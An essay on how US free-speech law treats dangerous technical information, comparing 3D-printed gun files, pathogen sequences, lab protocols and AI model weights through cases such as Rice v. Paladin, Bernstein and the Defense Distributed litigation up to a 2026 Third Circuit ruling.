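# Gun Blueprints, Pathogen Data and AI Models: Where Free Speech for Technical Information Should Stop

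## What gun files, pathogen sequences and AI models are, and the free-speech rules they meet

Gun designs, virus genomes and the contents of AI models are all shared as computer files, which anyone with an internet connection can publish worldwide at almost no cost. In the United States, a government that wants to stop publication must contend with the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Gun-rights and digital-rights groups have invoked it for more than a decade to defend posting designs for 3D-printed guns. Yet someone who agrees with them may well object to posting a guide to building a dangerous virus, or to releasing an AI model that can walk a beginner through the process.

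The two opinions do not obviously fit together. All of this is true information about how to make something dangerous, and in each case the publisher hurts nobody directly, because someone else has to use it. The items differ most obviously in how many people they could kill, since a gun threatens the people within range and a contagious virus can go on spreading. They also differ in who or what reads them and in how much work remains before anyone is hurt, and American law has so far paid more attention to those two differences than to the possible death toll.

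The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The usual remedy for bad speech is more speech, which works by exposing errors, so it does not reduce the risk from accurate instructions.

Most hazardous information is also dual-use, meaning that the same content serves lawful and harmful ends. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in *Crime-Facilitating Speech* (2005), compared it to guns, knives and alcohol, whose sellers usually can't know which customer will do harm. A ban on the harmful use alone misses a lot of it, since it happens out of sight. A ban on distribution stops the good uses along with the bad. Most rules for dual-use products therefore settle somewhere in between, for instance by restricting certain forms of the product or certain ways of selling it. (Biologists have a narrower term, "dual-use research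 of concern", for legitimate research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm, and it has its own set of rules.)

### Four items side by side

| Item | What it is | Who or what reads it | What else it takes before anyone is hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-to-print gun file | A digital design that a 3D printer can turn into an object with little further human work | Software and a machine | A printer or milling machine, raw material, some bought parts, assembly, ammunition, a shooter |
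| Pathogen sequence | The order of genetic letters in a disease-causing organism, as text | Analysis software and trained biologists | Synthetic DNA, a laboratory, a good deal of skill, a release |
| Written laboratory protocol | Instructions for carrying out an experiment | A person | Biological material, equipment, practical skill, a release |
| Model weights | The numbers learned in training that determine what an AI model does | A computer, whose output a person then reads | Computing hardware, then nearly everything the reader of a protocol needs |

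The gun file is the closest of the four to a finished object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, described the process in 2018. The design file describes a shape, a second program works out the path that the machine's nozzle or cutter must follow, and the machine makes the part. Because plastic is weak and melts, the EFF thought metal milling was the more relevant technology, and it priced a suitable machine at about $1,700. It added that, realistically, a person would buy the unregulated parts and make only the regulated ones. Nobody can print the ammunition. Dan von Sohsten is less reassuring in *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), writing that anyone with a consumer-grade printer can have a working firearm in hours. In both accounts, the file and the machine replace much of the skill that a gunsmith once had to learn.

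A viral genome sequence looks more alarming than a gun file but does much less on its own, because text cannot infect anybody. GenBank, the US government's public sequence archive, holds the genomes of several dangerous viruses, and scientists use such records to design vaccines and diagnostic tests and to track outbreaks. Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) called access to synthetic DNA critical for turning any biological design into a physical agent, and so placed the boundary between the digital and the physical at that step.

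The protocol is the only item written entirely for human readers, which makes it the most like a book. It is also incomplete in a way that a gun file is not, because it leaves out what Sandbrink calls "tacit knowledge", the part of laboratory skill that people rarely write down or can't put into words. Sandbrink gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and access to relevant protocols but still failed to produce a disease-causing form of anthrax.

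Model weights are harder to classify. A person who read the billions of numbers in a large model would learn no biology from them. A computer runs them, much as a printer runs a gun file, but the output is usually text for a person. The user is then in roughly the same position as someone reading a protocol, except that a language model can fit its explanation to a non-expert and bring up problems the non-expert did not know to ask about. Sandbrink stressed this difference when GPT-4 was the leading example. He separated language models from biological design tools, which are AI systems that learn from biological data and help specialists design proteins or other biological agents. He expected language models to increase the number of people who could do harm, and design tools to increase the amount of harm that skilled people could do. He called most of these risks speculative at the time,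 but it was already clear that once a developer has released the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and pass on the altered model.

### Rules that do not follow the danger

Of the four, the gun file could lead to the fewest deaths, yet it is the one that US law singles out for its format. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, still keep certain software and technology for producing a firearm under export control when someone posts it online in a form ready for a printer or milling machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs those controls, cited national security and foreign policy. New Jersey goes further and makes it a crime to distribute such files to people who are not licensed gun makers. Meanwhile, anyone can download the genomes of several dangerous viruses, the rules on hazardous biology fall mainly on laboratories and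 research funding, and the legal status of model weights is unsettled. The likeliest explanation is that the gun rule grew out of lists of weapons for export, the sequence databases grew out of a scientific habit of sharing data, and no legislature ever compared the risks of the two.

### How a US court approaches a ban on publishing

Lawyers distinguish two questions that people treat as one in ordinary talk about "free speech". Coverage is whether the First Amendment applies at all, and protection is whether the speaker wins once it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech*, an overview for members of Congress, lists both among the common questions in a free-speech case: whether the government is regulating speech or "non-expressive conduct", and whether the speech is of a protected kind.

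The First Amendment easily covers a written protocol, because it is prose, but whether it covers a gun file is the main dispute. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes New Jersey, rejected the claim that all computer code is protected speech, but did not decide the status of the gun files before it. Von Sohsten finds no federal court that has ruled on the merits of that question. Volokh noticed early on that the result could be odd. Even if courts come to treat code as merely a working part of a machine, the First Amendment still covers a plain-English description of the same procedure, which is dangerous precisely because it communicates to humans.

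If the First Amendment covers an item, a court next asks whether the law restricting it is content-based or content-neutral. The Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University defines a content-based law as one that discriminates against speech because of the substance of what it communicates, and a content-neutral law as one that applies without regard to substance. A ban on publishing weapon designs is therefore content-based, while a night-time limit on loudspeakers is neutral. The American Civil Liberties Union's primer *First Amendment 101* (2026) also counts laws that target speech by its function or purpose as content-based. So a legislature can't easily avoid that category by banning files for what they do rather than what they are about, and would have to show that the files aren't speech in the first place.

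Content-based laws generally face strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government purpose (ABA Journal, 2022). Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial relation to an important purpose. Few speech restrictions survive strict scrutiny, and Volokh found in 2005 that the Supreme Court had almost never upheld one under that test.

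Applying strict scrutiny to a law that restricts dual-use information may not settle whether the law stands. Preventing murder or an epidemic is surely a compelling purpose, so the outcome depends on whether the law is narrowly tailored, and Volokh thought that test ambiguous. On a demanding reading, a law may stop the harmful uses only if it does not substantially interfere with the lawful ones, so a ban on a genome that vaccine researchers rely on would fail. A more lenient reading would accept some loss of lawful use where nothing milder would prevent the harm, and the same ban might stand.

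A prior restraint is a government order or licence rule that stops publication before it happens, and American courts distrust it more than punishment afterwards. The gun dispute began with one in 2013, when the State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas nonprofit whose founder wanted to make gun control technologically irrelevant, to take its designs offline. The department's theory was that posting them was an export and needed prior approval. The EFF objected that the licensing system had no binding standards, no deadline for a decision and no oversight by a judge. The government settled in 2018, and by von Sohsten's account a State Department spokesman later confirmed that the Justice Department had expected to lose on First Amendment grounds. However, in 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin did impose a prior restraint on technical information, barring a magazine from printing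 an article on how to construct a hydrogen bomb.

### Why the test for incitement fits instructions badly

People who defend the publication of dangerous instructions often cite the most protective rule in American speech law, which the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). A Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio had invited a television reporter to film a rally, where he gave a speech about possible "revengeance" against the government. The state convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish the advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and such action is likely to result. It distinguished the abstract teaching that violence is justified from "preparing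 a group for violent action and steeling it to such action".

Imminence is the most important part of that test, for a reason specific to persuasion. If a speaker urges a crime for next month, other people have time to argue back and the listener has time to cool down. When a crowd is about to act, there is no time for either. Volokh points out that this reasoning doesn't apply to instructions, which generally appeal to people who plan and seldom to people who act on impulse. A recipe for a sophisticated bomb is at least as dangerous months before an attack as the day before, and a counter-argument doesn't make a reader forget it. Applied literally, *Brandenburg* would protect nearly every technical manual, even the most dangerous, because readers don't usually act on them right away.

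Some courts have applied *Brandenburg* anyway. Volokh found two federal appeals decisions, one on tax evasion and one on advice to a gang, that used it to protect even intentional help with crime. He found more decisions that denied this protection, in cases about drug-making, tax fraud and contract killing.

### The hit-man manual

The best known of these began in Maryland in March 1993, when James Perry, a contract killer, murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred Horn's former husband had hired Perry because he wanted the $2 million that Trevor held from a legal settlement. Perry owned *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, published by Paladin Enterprises, and had followed many of its instructions. Relatives of the victims sued the publisher for aiding and abetting the killings. The trial court dismissed the case,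 partly on the grounds that the book taught murder but did not incite it, and so was protected under *Brandenburg*.

The federal appeals court for the region reversed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Judge Luttig (1997) started from the settled rule that helping a criminal is a crime even when the help consists of words. Courts had already applied the rule to a seller of mail-order drug-making instructions and to speakers who showed audiences how to file false tax returns. Luttig read *Brandenburg* as protecting people who argue that lawbreaking is right, and *Hit Man* made no such argument. Its directions were so detailed, he wrote, that the instructor might as well have been standing next to the killer.

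The remaining issue was intent, and here the case was very unusual. To get a clean ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin had formally conceded that it meant to attract and assist criminals, and that it knew and intended that they would use the book to plan murders. It later argued that it had conceded only that misuse was foreseeable. Luttig rejected this, and added that a jury could find intent even without the concession, from the book's declared purpose and its glorification of killing. He also wrote that, for material distributed to a wide public, the First Amendment may well bar liability where the publisher merely knew or could foresee that somebody would misuse it. The court sent the case back for trial without finding Paladin liable. The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported, which left the decision in place.

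*Rice* shows that instructions can lose their protection, but it gives a government little to use against the four items above because it depends on the publisher's purpose. A virologist who deposits a genome wants other scientists to use it, and a company that releases model weights wants customers or prestige. Each may know that a stranger could misuse the file, but Luttig hesitated to punish that sort of knowledge. People who post gun files can usually point to a political motive too. Volokh found copies of *Hit Man* on websites whose owners apparently wanted only to defy censorship, so a law that requires criminal intent would not cover them. A would-be killer could still learn as much from their copies as from Paladin's.

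Volokh concluded that the speaker's intent is a poor basis for deciding what speech to restrict. He would allow restrictions when the speaker gives information to a few people the speaker knows are likely to use it for crime, or when the information has virtually no lawful use. More tentatively, he would also allow them when the information facilitates extraordinarily serious harm, "such as nuclear or biological attacks". Only this last exception treats a virus guide differently from a gun file because of how severe the harm could be, and Volokh admitted that it would be hard to define and would restrict some valuable speech.

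The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on instructions published to the general public, though it has come close. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), it upheld a law against encouraging illegal immigration by reading it to cover only the intentional solicitation or facilitation of particular unlawful acts. *Freedom of Speech and Criminal Solicitation*, a law-review article written in response, warns against extending that approach and argues for keeping the *Brandenburg* test for all advocacy with more than minimal constitutional value.

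Courts in other democracies weigh speech against safety sooner. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but permits restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society" for purposes such as public safety and the prevention of crime. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms allows "reasonable limits" that the government can justify. Under either text, a judge still has to decide whether a ban on a gun file or a genome is proportionate to the danger, but whether the file counts as speech or as part of a machine matters much less.

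## The case for free publication: punish the act, not the information

The groups that defend posting gun files mostly don't deny that somebody may use one to kill, but they dispute who should be held responsible. In 2018 the EFF stated its general rule that, unless speech amounts to a conspiracy or incites immediate violence, "the legal responsibility falls on the people who decide to break the law". Under that rule, a government worried about printed guns would pursue the person who sells one illegally or shoots somebody with it, and would not restrict the file.

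Congress has already made many of those acts crimes. Selling homemade, unmarked guns generally requires a licence, and the Undetectable Firearms Act forbids an all-plastic gun unless the maker adds metal that a detector can find. Prosecutors have also used export law against people who tried to send drone and missile plans to China. Judge Edith Jones listed such cases in her dissent in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016). She also reported that Defense Distributed itself accepts that anyone who emails classified technical data to foreigners can be prosecuted.

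The company takes a more absolute position on its own files. In June 2026, after the Third Circuit rejected its claim that all code is protected speech, the company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights membership group, asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal. In *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*, their lawyer, Flores (2026), describes New Jersey's law as an effort "to suppress publication" and objects to making publishers show, file by file, that their code expresses something.

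Banning gun files would also affect many people who never hurt anyone. Federal law lets people make guns for their own use, though 16 states regulate the practice, according to *3D-Printed Guns Are Getting Good* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*. Alex Holladay, who tests and reviews gun designs, told the magazine that users include competitive shooters and people who want to protect their homes. He says the files contain only information. But the article also reports that California police recovered 26 untraceable "ghost guns" at crime scenes in 2015 and more than 12,000 in 2021. Most ghost guns came from mail-order kits, so we can't tell from those figures how many were made from files.

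### Two professors and their encryption code

Better evidence for the lawful-use argument comes from the 1990s, when the United States treated encryption software as a munition. Officials reasonably worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to hide their messages. The same technology now protects ordinary people from criminals online.

Daniel Bernstein, later a mathematics and computer science professor in Chicago, wrote an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He wanted to publish it as an academic paper, as source code that took up fewer than four printed pages, and as English instructions that translated the code almost word for word. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for all three, and cleared the paper only after he sued. He was also making a political point, since Snuffle showed how to build encryption,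 which the rules restricted, out of a "one-way hash function", which they didn't. Hash functions are common programs that turn an input into a fixed-length output from which nobody can recover the original. The code that Bernstein submitted left out the hash function, so it couldn't encrypt anything by itself.

In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein. Fletcher (1999) wrote for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* that humans write and read source code, and that a computer can't run it until another program translates it. She found that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code could make a machine do. Fletcher replied that a little functionality doesn't remove the protection that expression would otherwise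 have. She pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and that nobody would want that to give officials power over speech.

The holding was narrower than the common summary, "code is speech". Fletcher declined to say that all software is expressive, and did not choose between strict and intermediate scrutiny. She struck down the rules because officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, applications referred to the President had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. It seems to follow that a licensing scheme with clear criteria, a time limit and judicial review might have survived.

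The ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The rehearing never happened, and according to the Third Circuit's opinion, which Flores attached to his request, the Ninth Circuit later dropped it as moot. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, although judges still find it useful. In 2018, the EFF recalled having "successfully argued" that the encryption controls were unconstitutional, but did not mention that the opinion had been withdrawn.

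Peter Junger's case did leave a binding precedent, but a weaker one. Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also feared that the rules might keep him from admitting foreign students to his class. In 1997 the Commerce Department, which had taken over the licensing of civilian encryption, told him that four of his five programs fell under its controls. He could export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but would need a licence to export the electronic version if it included the controlled software. That distinction seems unlikely to have stopped foreign spies, since anyone could type in the printed code.

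In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. Martin compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. He added that courts should consider what the code does when they judge a regulation, and that national security can outweigh the interest in speech. Since the government had just rewritten its encryption rules, he sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether they violated the First Amendment. The most useful part of the opinion for later publishers is probably the requirement, taken from the Supreme Court, that a government defending such rules show that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural".

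### The Liberator and the two-year wait

Defense Distributed began posting gun files in late 2012, including files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made largely of plastic. People downloaded the Liberator files hundreds of thousands of times. On May 8, 2013, the State Department wrote that the company might have released controlled technical data without permission, and told it to take the files down until the department decided whether they were controlled. The company complied. The regulations set a 45-day target for such decisions, but the department took nearly two years and then refused to exempt most of the files.

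The company would now have needed a licence to post those files. The department could refuse one for the sake of world peace or national security, or whenever refusal was "otherwise advisable", and the regulations excluded court review. Jones observed that in almost forty years the department had never before enforced these controls against anyone for posting files on the internet.

The EFF noted that other groups were publishing similar designs when the government silenced Defense Distributed in 2013. It thought it quite possible that officials were reacting to the opinions of the company's founder, Cody Wilson, and suspected the same motive when a later administration gave way in 2018. It had no proof in either case, and argued that when officials have so much discretion, abuses are very difficult to prove one case at a time. The files were equally dangerous in both years, so something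 else must explain at least part of the government's change of position.

### The Fifth Circuit weighs two mistakes

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation sued and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the rules while the case went on. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused by two votes to one in September 2016, without deciding whether the files were speech.

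For the majority, Davis compared the harm from each way the interim decision could be wrong. If the court refused the injunction and the company later won, the company would have lost its rights for a time. If the court granted it and the government later won, foreign websites would already have copied everything the company had posted, as they had copied the Liberator, and the files "would never go away". Davis found for the government because this second harm would be permanent. The plaintiffs had objected that the Liberator was already available everywhere, but he answered that they also intended to post new designs, including files for milling metal rifle parts.

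Jones thought this let the government win merely by mentioning national security. She believed strict scrutiny applied because a file for a gun part needed approval while a file for jewellery or a model airplane did not. She also thought the rule was far too broad. The department treated posting anything online as an "export" because a foreigner might read it, yet it allowed the same data to circulate at American trade shows and in libraries, which foreigners can also visit. The Liberator needs a metal firing pin, which undercuts the government's warning about terrorists carrying undetectable pistols. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the Justice Department's own lawyers had repeatedly warned that requiring approval for unclassified technical publications would probably be unconstitutional.

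More broadly, she feared that the government would extend this power to other technologies. "Tomorrow's targets may be drones, cybersecurity, or robotic devices", she wrote. She gave the example of CNET, a technology news site that had published an unredacted document on government surveillance drones in 2013. On the department's theory, CNET might have needed a licence. At the hearing, the government's lawyer gave no definite answer when asked whether the department would regulate such technical data in library books or in *Popular Mechanics*.

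The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, took up the point when the plaintiffs went to the Supreme Court. In *Brief for the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioners*, Shapiro and DeWitt (2017) cited university objections to a proposed revision of the arms rules. The University of Minnesota understood the proposal to mean that the only safe way to make such information public was with government authorisation. Shapiro and DeWitt also imagined agencies demanding permission for a grandmother's cookie recipe because someone in an embargoed country might read it, though they conceded that such examples may seem silly. The EFF's more plausible list includes instructions for treating tear-gas injuries, reports on government surveillance and work on artificial intelligence.

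This slippery-slope argument has some historical support, because the government had already applied the arms-export rules to Bernstein's mathematics. The government has also loosened those rules, for encryption in 2000 and later for guns. This record is a strong reason not to give officials a standard like "otherwise advisable", but a much weaker reason to oppose a rule that names one narrow kind of file.

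The plaintiffs lost their remaining appeals. Blackman (2017) reported in *5th Circuit Denies Rehearing En Banc in Defense Distributed v. Department of State* that five Fifth Circuit judges, a minority, wanted the full court to rehear the case. The Supreme Court then declined to take it, according to the docket on Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al*.

### From the 2018 settlement to the present export rule

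In the summer of 2018 the government settled, giving Defense Distributed permission to publish and changing the regulations to allow it. A group of states immediately sued, arguing that the State Department had changed its policy without the justification that the Administrative Procedure Act requires. A federal court in Seattle ordered the files offline. The EFF complained that the court had ordered a takedown "without any First Amendment analysis". For the second time, judges had kept the files off the internet without deciding whether they were speech. Defense Distributed began mailing USB drives and memory cards to its customers.

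In January 2020 the State and Commerce Departments tried a more permanent solution, issuing matching rules that moved most non-automatic guns and related technical data from State's munitions list to Commerce's less restrictive export controls. Those controls generally exempt freely available information, so the transfer alone would have left the gun files entirely unrestricted. Commerce therefore wrote an exception that kept some of them restricted. The states thought the exception too weak and sued again, and in March the Seattle court blocked the transfer for gun files only.

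The Ninth Circuit lifted that block in April 2021, in *Washington v. Department of State*. A divided panel held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decisions to add items to the munitions list or remove them, so the states could not challenge a decision to relax the rules. Jones had written that this same lack of review should invalidate the licensing scheme when it silenced a publisher. The Ninth Circuit also left the First Amendment question undecided.

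Commerce's exception, the rule now in force, covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, the main parts that the law treats as the gun itself. It applies only to material posted on the internet in an electronic format ready for insertion into a 3D printer, a computer-controlled milling machine or similar equipment. Anyone who wants to post such a file where foreigners can download it needs an export licence first. The exception does not cover a written description of how to build the same gun. It is less clear whether it covers a design file that ordinary software can quickly convert into machine instructions.

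Federal law therefore tolerates gun files only in part. It lets Americans share them with one another, as even Davis accepted, but requires a licence to post them worldwide in machine-ready form. Defense Distributed's website now blocks visitors from outside the United States and unlicensed people in New Jersey. Hobbyists still trade design files online, Reason reported, and California has sued one of the platforms they use.

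### Does the argument need the harm to be small?

Waiting for a crime and then punishing it makes sense only if the damage stays near the person who caused it, the police can find that person, and the threat of prison deters at least some people. Shootings often meet these conditions. But a contagious virus could keep killing long after the police arrested whoever released it, and an attacker who expected to die in the outbreak would have no reason to fear a trial. This part of the case for free publication does depend on the size of the harm.

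The demand for proof has a similar problem. The EFF wants restrictions only where they are necessary "to address a proven harm". Gun crimes are common enough to produce statistics, but no known epidemic has started with someone building a virus from published data, and a court that waited for one would get its proof too late. Davis's comparison of temporary and permanent mistakes is also much more persuasive when the permanent mistake involves a recipe for a pandemic rather than a one-shot pistol.

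Defenders can reply that they never asked for an absolute rule. Shapiro and DeWitt accept that many limits on passing sensitive information to foreign nationals could survive strict scrutiny, and that a "grave and immediate threat to national security" can justify even a prior restraint. Fletcher, in a footnote, left room for the same exception when publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The EFF says that experts disagree about whether a carefully drawn rule on printed guns could pass the constitutional test, and insists only that the government be held to that test.

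A strict reading of "immediate" would exclude the case that seems to need the exception most. Instructions for making a virus might sit unused for ten years and still work, whereas the standard example, a troopship's sailing date, is dangerous to reveal for only a few days. The judge who stopped the hydrogen-bomb article in 1979 evidently did not read the word so strictly, since nobody can build a hydrogen bomb quickly, and Fletcher cited his decision among her examples. A defender of free publication could accept that looser reading for mass-casualty weapons without conceding much elsewhere.

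Their other reply applies even when the potential harm is large. Judges are most likely to defer to officials who describe a catastrophe, so the danger of unchecked discretion may well grow with the stakes. A mistaken refusal can also do more harm in biology. The EFF pointed out that, under the State Department's reasoning, anyone who wanted to explain online how to diagnose a biological attack had to ask permission first. An official who delayed that explanation could cause deaths and would probably never learn of them.

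That is an argument for tightly controlling the censor, and American law already has a model. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed time limit and a prompt decision by a judge, and it made the censor go to court and carry the burden of proof. In Jones's view, the arms-export rules of 2013 met none of these requirements. A licensing rule for a short list of pathogen data could in principle meet them all, though the government might have to explain in open court exactly why the data are dangerous.

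## The case from function: a file that makes a thing is not speech

The *Freedman* safeguards apply only if the First Amendment covers the material, and many people think it doesn't cover some files. In their view, anyone may explain how a gun works or argue that everybody should own one, but a file that makes a machine produce a gun is a tool, and a legislature may regulate it like other tools. Everytown for Gun Safety (2018), a gun-control group, took this position in a brief supporting the states that sued over the federal settlement. It called downloadable guns "purely functional" code, with no expressive value for the First Amendment to protect.

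The law professor Orin Kerr had made the general argument in a 2000 essay on whether courts were overprotecting code. Almost any act can teach something to a person who watches it. Robbing a bank, he wrote, "provides the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob a bank", and a kick in the shins is an excellent way to communicate the concept of kicking. Nobody has a free-speech right to do either, so being able to convey information isn't enough to make something speech.

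Kerr's examples fit running a program better than publishing one. A kick hurts someone while it teaches them, but a posted gun file hurts nobody until someone else prints it. A better argument is that one reason to protect speech is that listeners can weigh what they hear, reject it or argue back, and a printer can do none of this. But the person who downloads the file still decides whether to print the gun and whether to shoot anyone. The file replaces only the gunsmith's skill, so people who rely on the function argument have to explain why replacing skill should matter to free speech. Their most likely answer is that a user who never needs to understand the file has received a product from its author rather than ideas.

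### Charts, a mushroom guide and a DVD program

Courts had already faced a similar problem with printed information. Pilots read aeronautical charts for information, yet courts have let people sue the maker of a faulty chart much as they would sue the maker of a faulty part. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), readers who had fallen ill after relying on a mushroom guide asked for the book to be treated the same way, but the Ninth Circuit refused. It compared a chart to a compass and called the book "pure thought and expression". The legal scholar Robert Post later attributed the special status of charts to the attitude of their users, who are invited into "a position of dependence" and rely on the chart without questioning it.

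Post's explanation also seems to fit the mushroom guide, since a forager with unfamiliar mushrooms depends on the book completely. The chart lawsuits also concerned mistakes. Making a publisher pay for an error is much milder than making it a crime to publish accurate information, so these cases give only modest support to a ban on gun files.

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) is closer. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had posted a program that unlocked the encryption on DVDs, both as source code and as object code, the translated version that a computer runs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids trafficking in such tools, and Corley argued that the First Amendment protected him. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, distinguished three audiences that a programmer might address through code.

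Code addressed only to a computer is never protected, because commands that trigger a semiconductor are not speech in the constitutional sense. Code addressed to a program's user may have some protection, depending on whether the program engages the user's mind or will. A momentary action that leads to an automatic result, such as a click, is not enough. For code addressed to other programmers, who can understand it, the court presumed that the First Amendment covers both source code and object code.

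Corley's program therefore counted as speech, but he still lost. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, reasoning that the law applied to the program only because the program could make a computer decrypt a disc. So a court can give a lot of weight to function without denying that code is speech. First Amendment coverage still matters, mainly because it requires officials to justify the law, when they would otherwise need to show almost nothing.

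### New Jersey's law

In July 2018, as the federal settlement was about to allow the release of the gun files, New Jersey's attorney general told Defense Distributed to stop publishing them for the state's residents. People could use the files, he wrote, to make untraceable guns and assault weapons that were illegal in New Jersey. He relied on ordinary nuisance and negligence law. In November the legislature passed a stronger law, which made it a second-degree crime to distribute certain files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer.

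The law covers computer-aided design files, and any other electronic instructions that take the form of a "digital model", if they "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun, a magazine or a component. "Distribute" includes publishing, displaying, sharing and advertising, whether or not anyone pays. The law doesn't require the sender to intend a crime, which removes the problem of intent that made the *Hit Man* case so unusual. It doesn't cover a prose description of the same gun, because that isn't a digital model.

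Defense Distributed complained that the words "may be used" were too vague, because a file that is useful to one programmer may be useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed. A jury would have to decide whether the file can program a printer to make a gun part, "irrespective of any other uses it may have". That question is clear enough, but it means that a file that can do this is illegal even if most of its uses are innocent.

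### What the Third Circuit decided

The panel's opinion of 12 February 2026, by Judge Cheryl Krause, accepted that the First Amendment can cover code. But it held that courts may not assume that it does, because code is inherently functional. Anyone claiming the protection must show that the particular use the law burdens involves expressing or communicating ideas. The First Amendment does not cover "[p]urely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent".

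To reach this result, Krause had to answer the comparison of code to a musical score from Junger's case. She replied that a score has no purely functional use, since composing and playing music are always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing. She added that legislatures may ban the distribution of ransomware, and that people injured by products that run on defective code may sue. Both points are sensible, but they don't settle the matter. A ransomware ban would very probably survive the intermediate scrutiny that *Corley* applied, so a court could uphold it without putting any code outside the First Amendment.

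The company also argued that its files are "information" and that the Supreme Court treats spreading information as speech. It cited *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), about a recording of an illegally intercepted telephone call, and *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), about data on which drugs doctors prescribe. Krause read both narrowly. The call in *Bartnicki* was a conversation about a teachers' union's bargaining strategy, and handing over the recording was like handing over a pamphlet. The sentence about information in *Sorrell* was a side remark. This reasoning applies well beyond guns, because it means a publisher of technical data can't win coverage simply by pointing out that data inform people.

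In place of a general rule, the Third Circuit told judges to look at the facts of each case, with five considerations in mind:

1. the technical nature of the code, for instance whether it is source code or object code;
2. how the writer or user interacts with it in practice;
3. who is communicating with whom, such as a programmer with a person or a person with a machine;
4. whether the code operates to perform a function, to express an idea, or both;
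5. what, if anything, the code communicates.

The court did not rank these or explain how to decide when they conflict. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) concluded that protection will depend on how "expressive" judges consider the code. That seems right, and it gives judges a lot of discretion.

It is also unclear which use of a file counts. A ban on distribution affects both the designer who wants to study a gun file and the buyer who wants to print it. Most gun files look expressive if the relevant use is study, but hardly any do if it is printing.

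### A narrow ground of decision

The panel never applied its test to a gun file, because it found that the company's complaint lacked enough detail. One of the two gaps it identified was that the company had not explained which of its files the law prohibited. The complaint listed several file formats, along with text files about federal gun laws, which New Jersey plainly doesn't ban. It also mentioned "files concerning" the Liberator, some of which, as far as the judges could tell, might be about the pistol's history.

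The complaint also lacked facts to show that the files were expressive. The company had alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which the court treated as a bare conclusion. The trial judge had described what was missing and offered the company a chance to amend the complaint. The company appealed instead, so the dismissal that the Third Circuit affirmed was final.

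Some of the court's puzzlement is hard to believe. Its opinion opens by describing files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol, and the company had conceded in its vagueness argument that the law clearly reached some of what it publishes. Still, the company could probably have filled both gaps with a few pages about how designers read and use each format. It presumably preferred to seek a ruling that all code is speech, and risked losing.

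Groups that followed the case describe the outcome very differently. Everytown Law claimed a broad victory under the title *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blamed the result on "legal technicalities and perceived factual deficiencies". The Foundation's account is closer to the opinion, in which the court said it had no occasion to decide whether design files are protected. But a ruling on pleading can have large effects. The law stays in force, and the next publisher has to prove expression before the state has to prove anything, which is why von Sohsten calls the decision both a new test and a new obstacle.

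### The petition to the Supreme Court

Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* that the full appeals court declined in April to rehear the case. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) followed on 10 August. Its main objection on the speech question is that the court considered function at the wrong stage. Threats cause fear and incitement causes crime, yet judges treat both as speech and then ask when a government may punish them. Defense Distributed argues that courts should likewise treat code as speech first and consider its practical effects only when deciding whether the restriction is justified.

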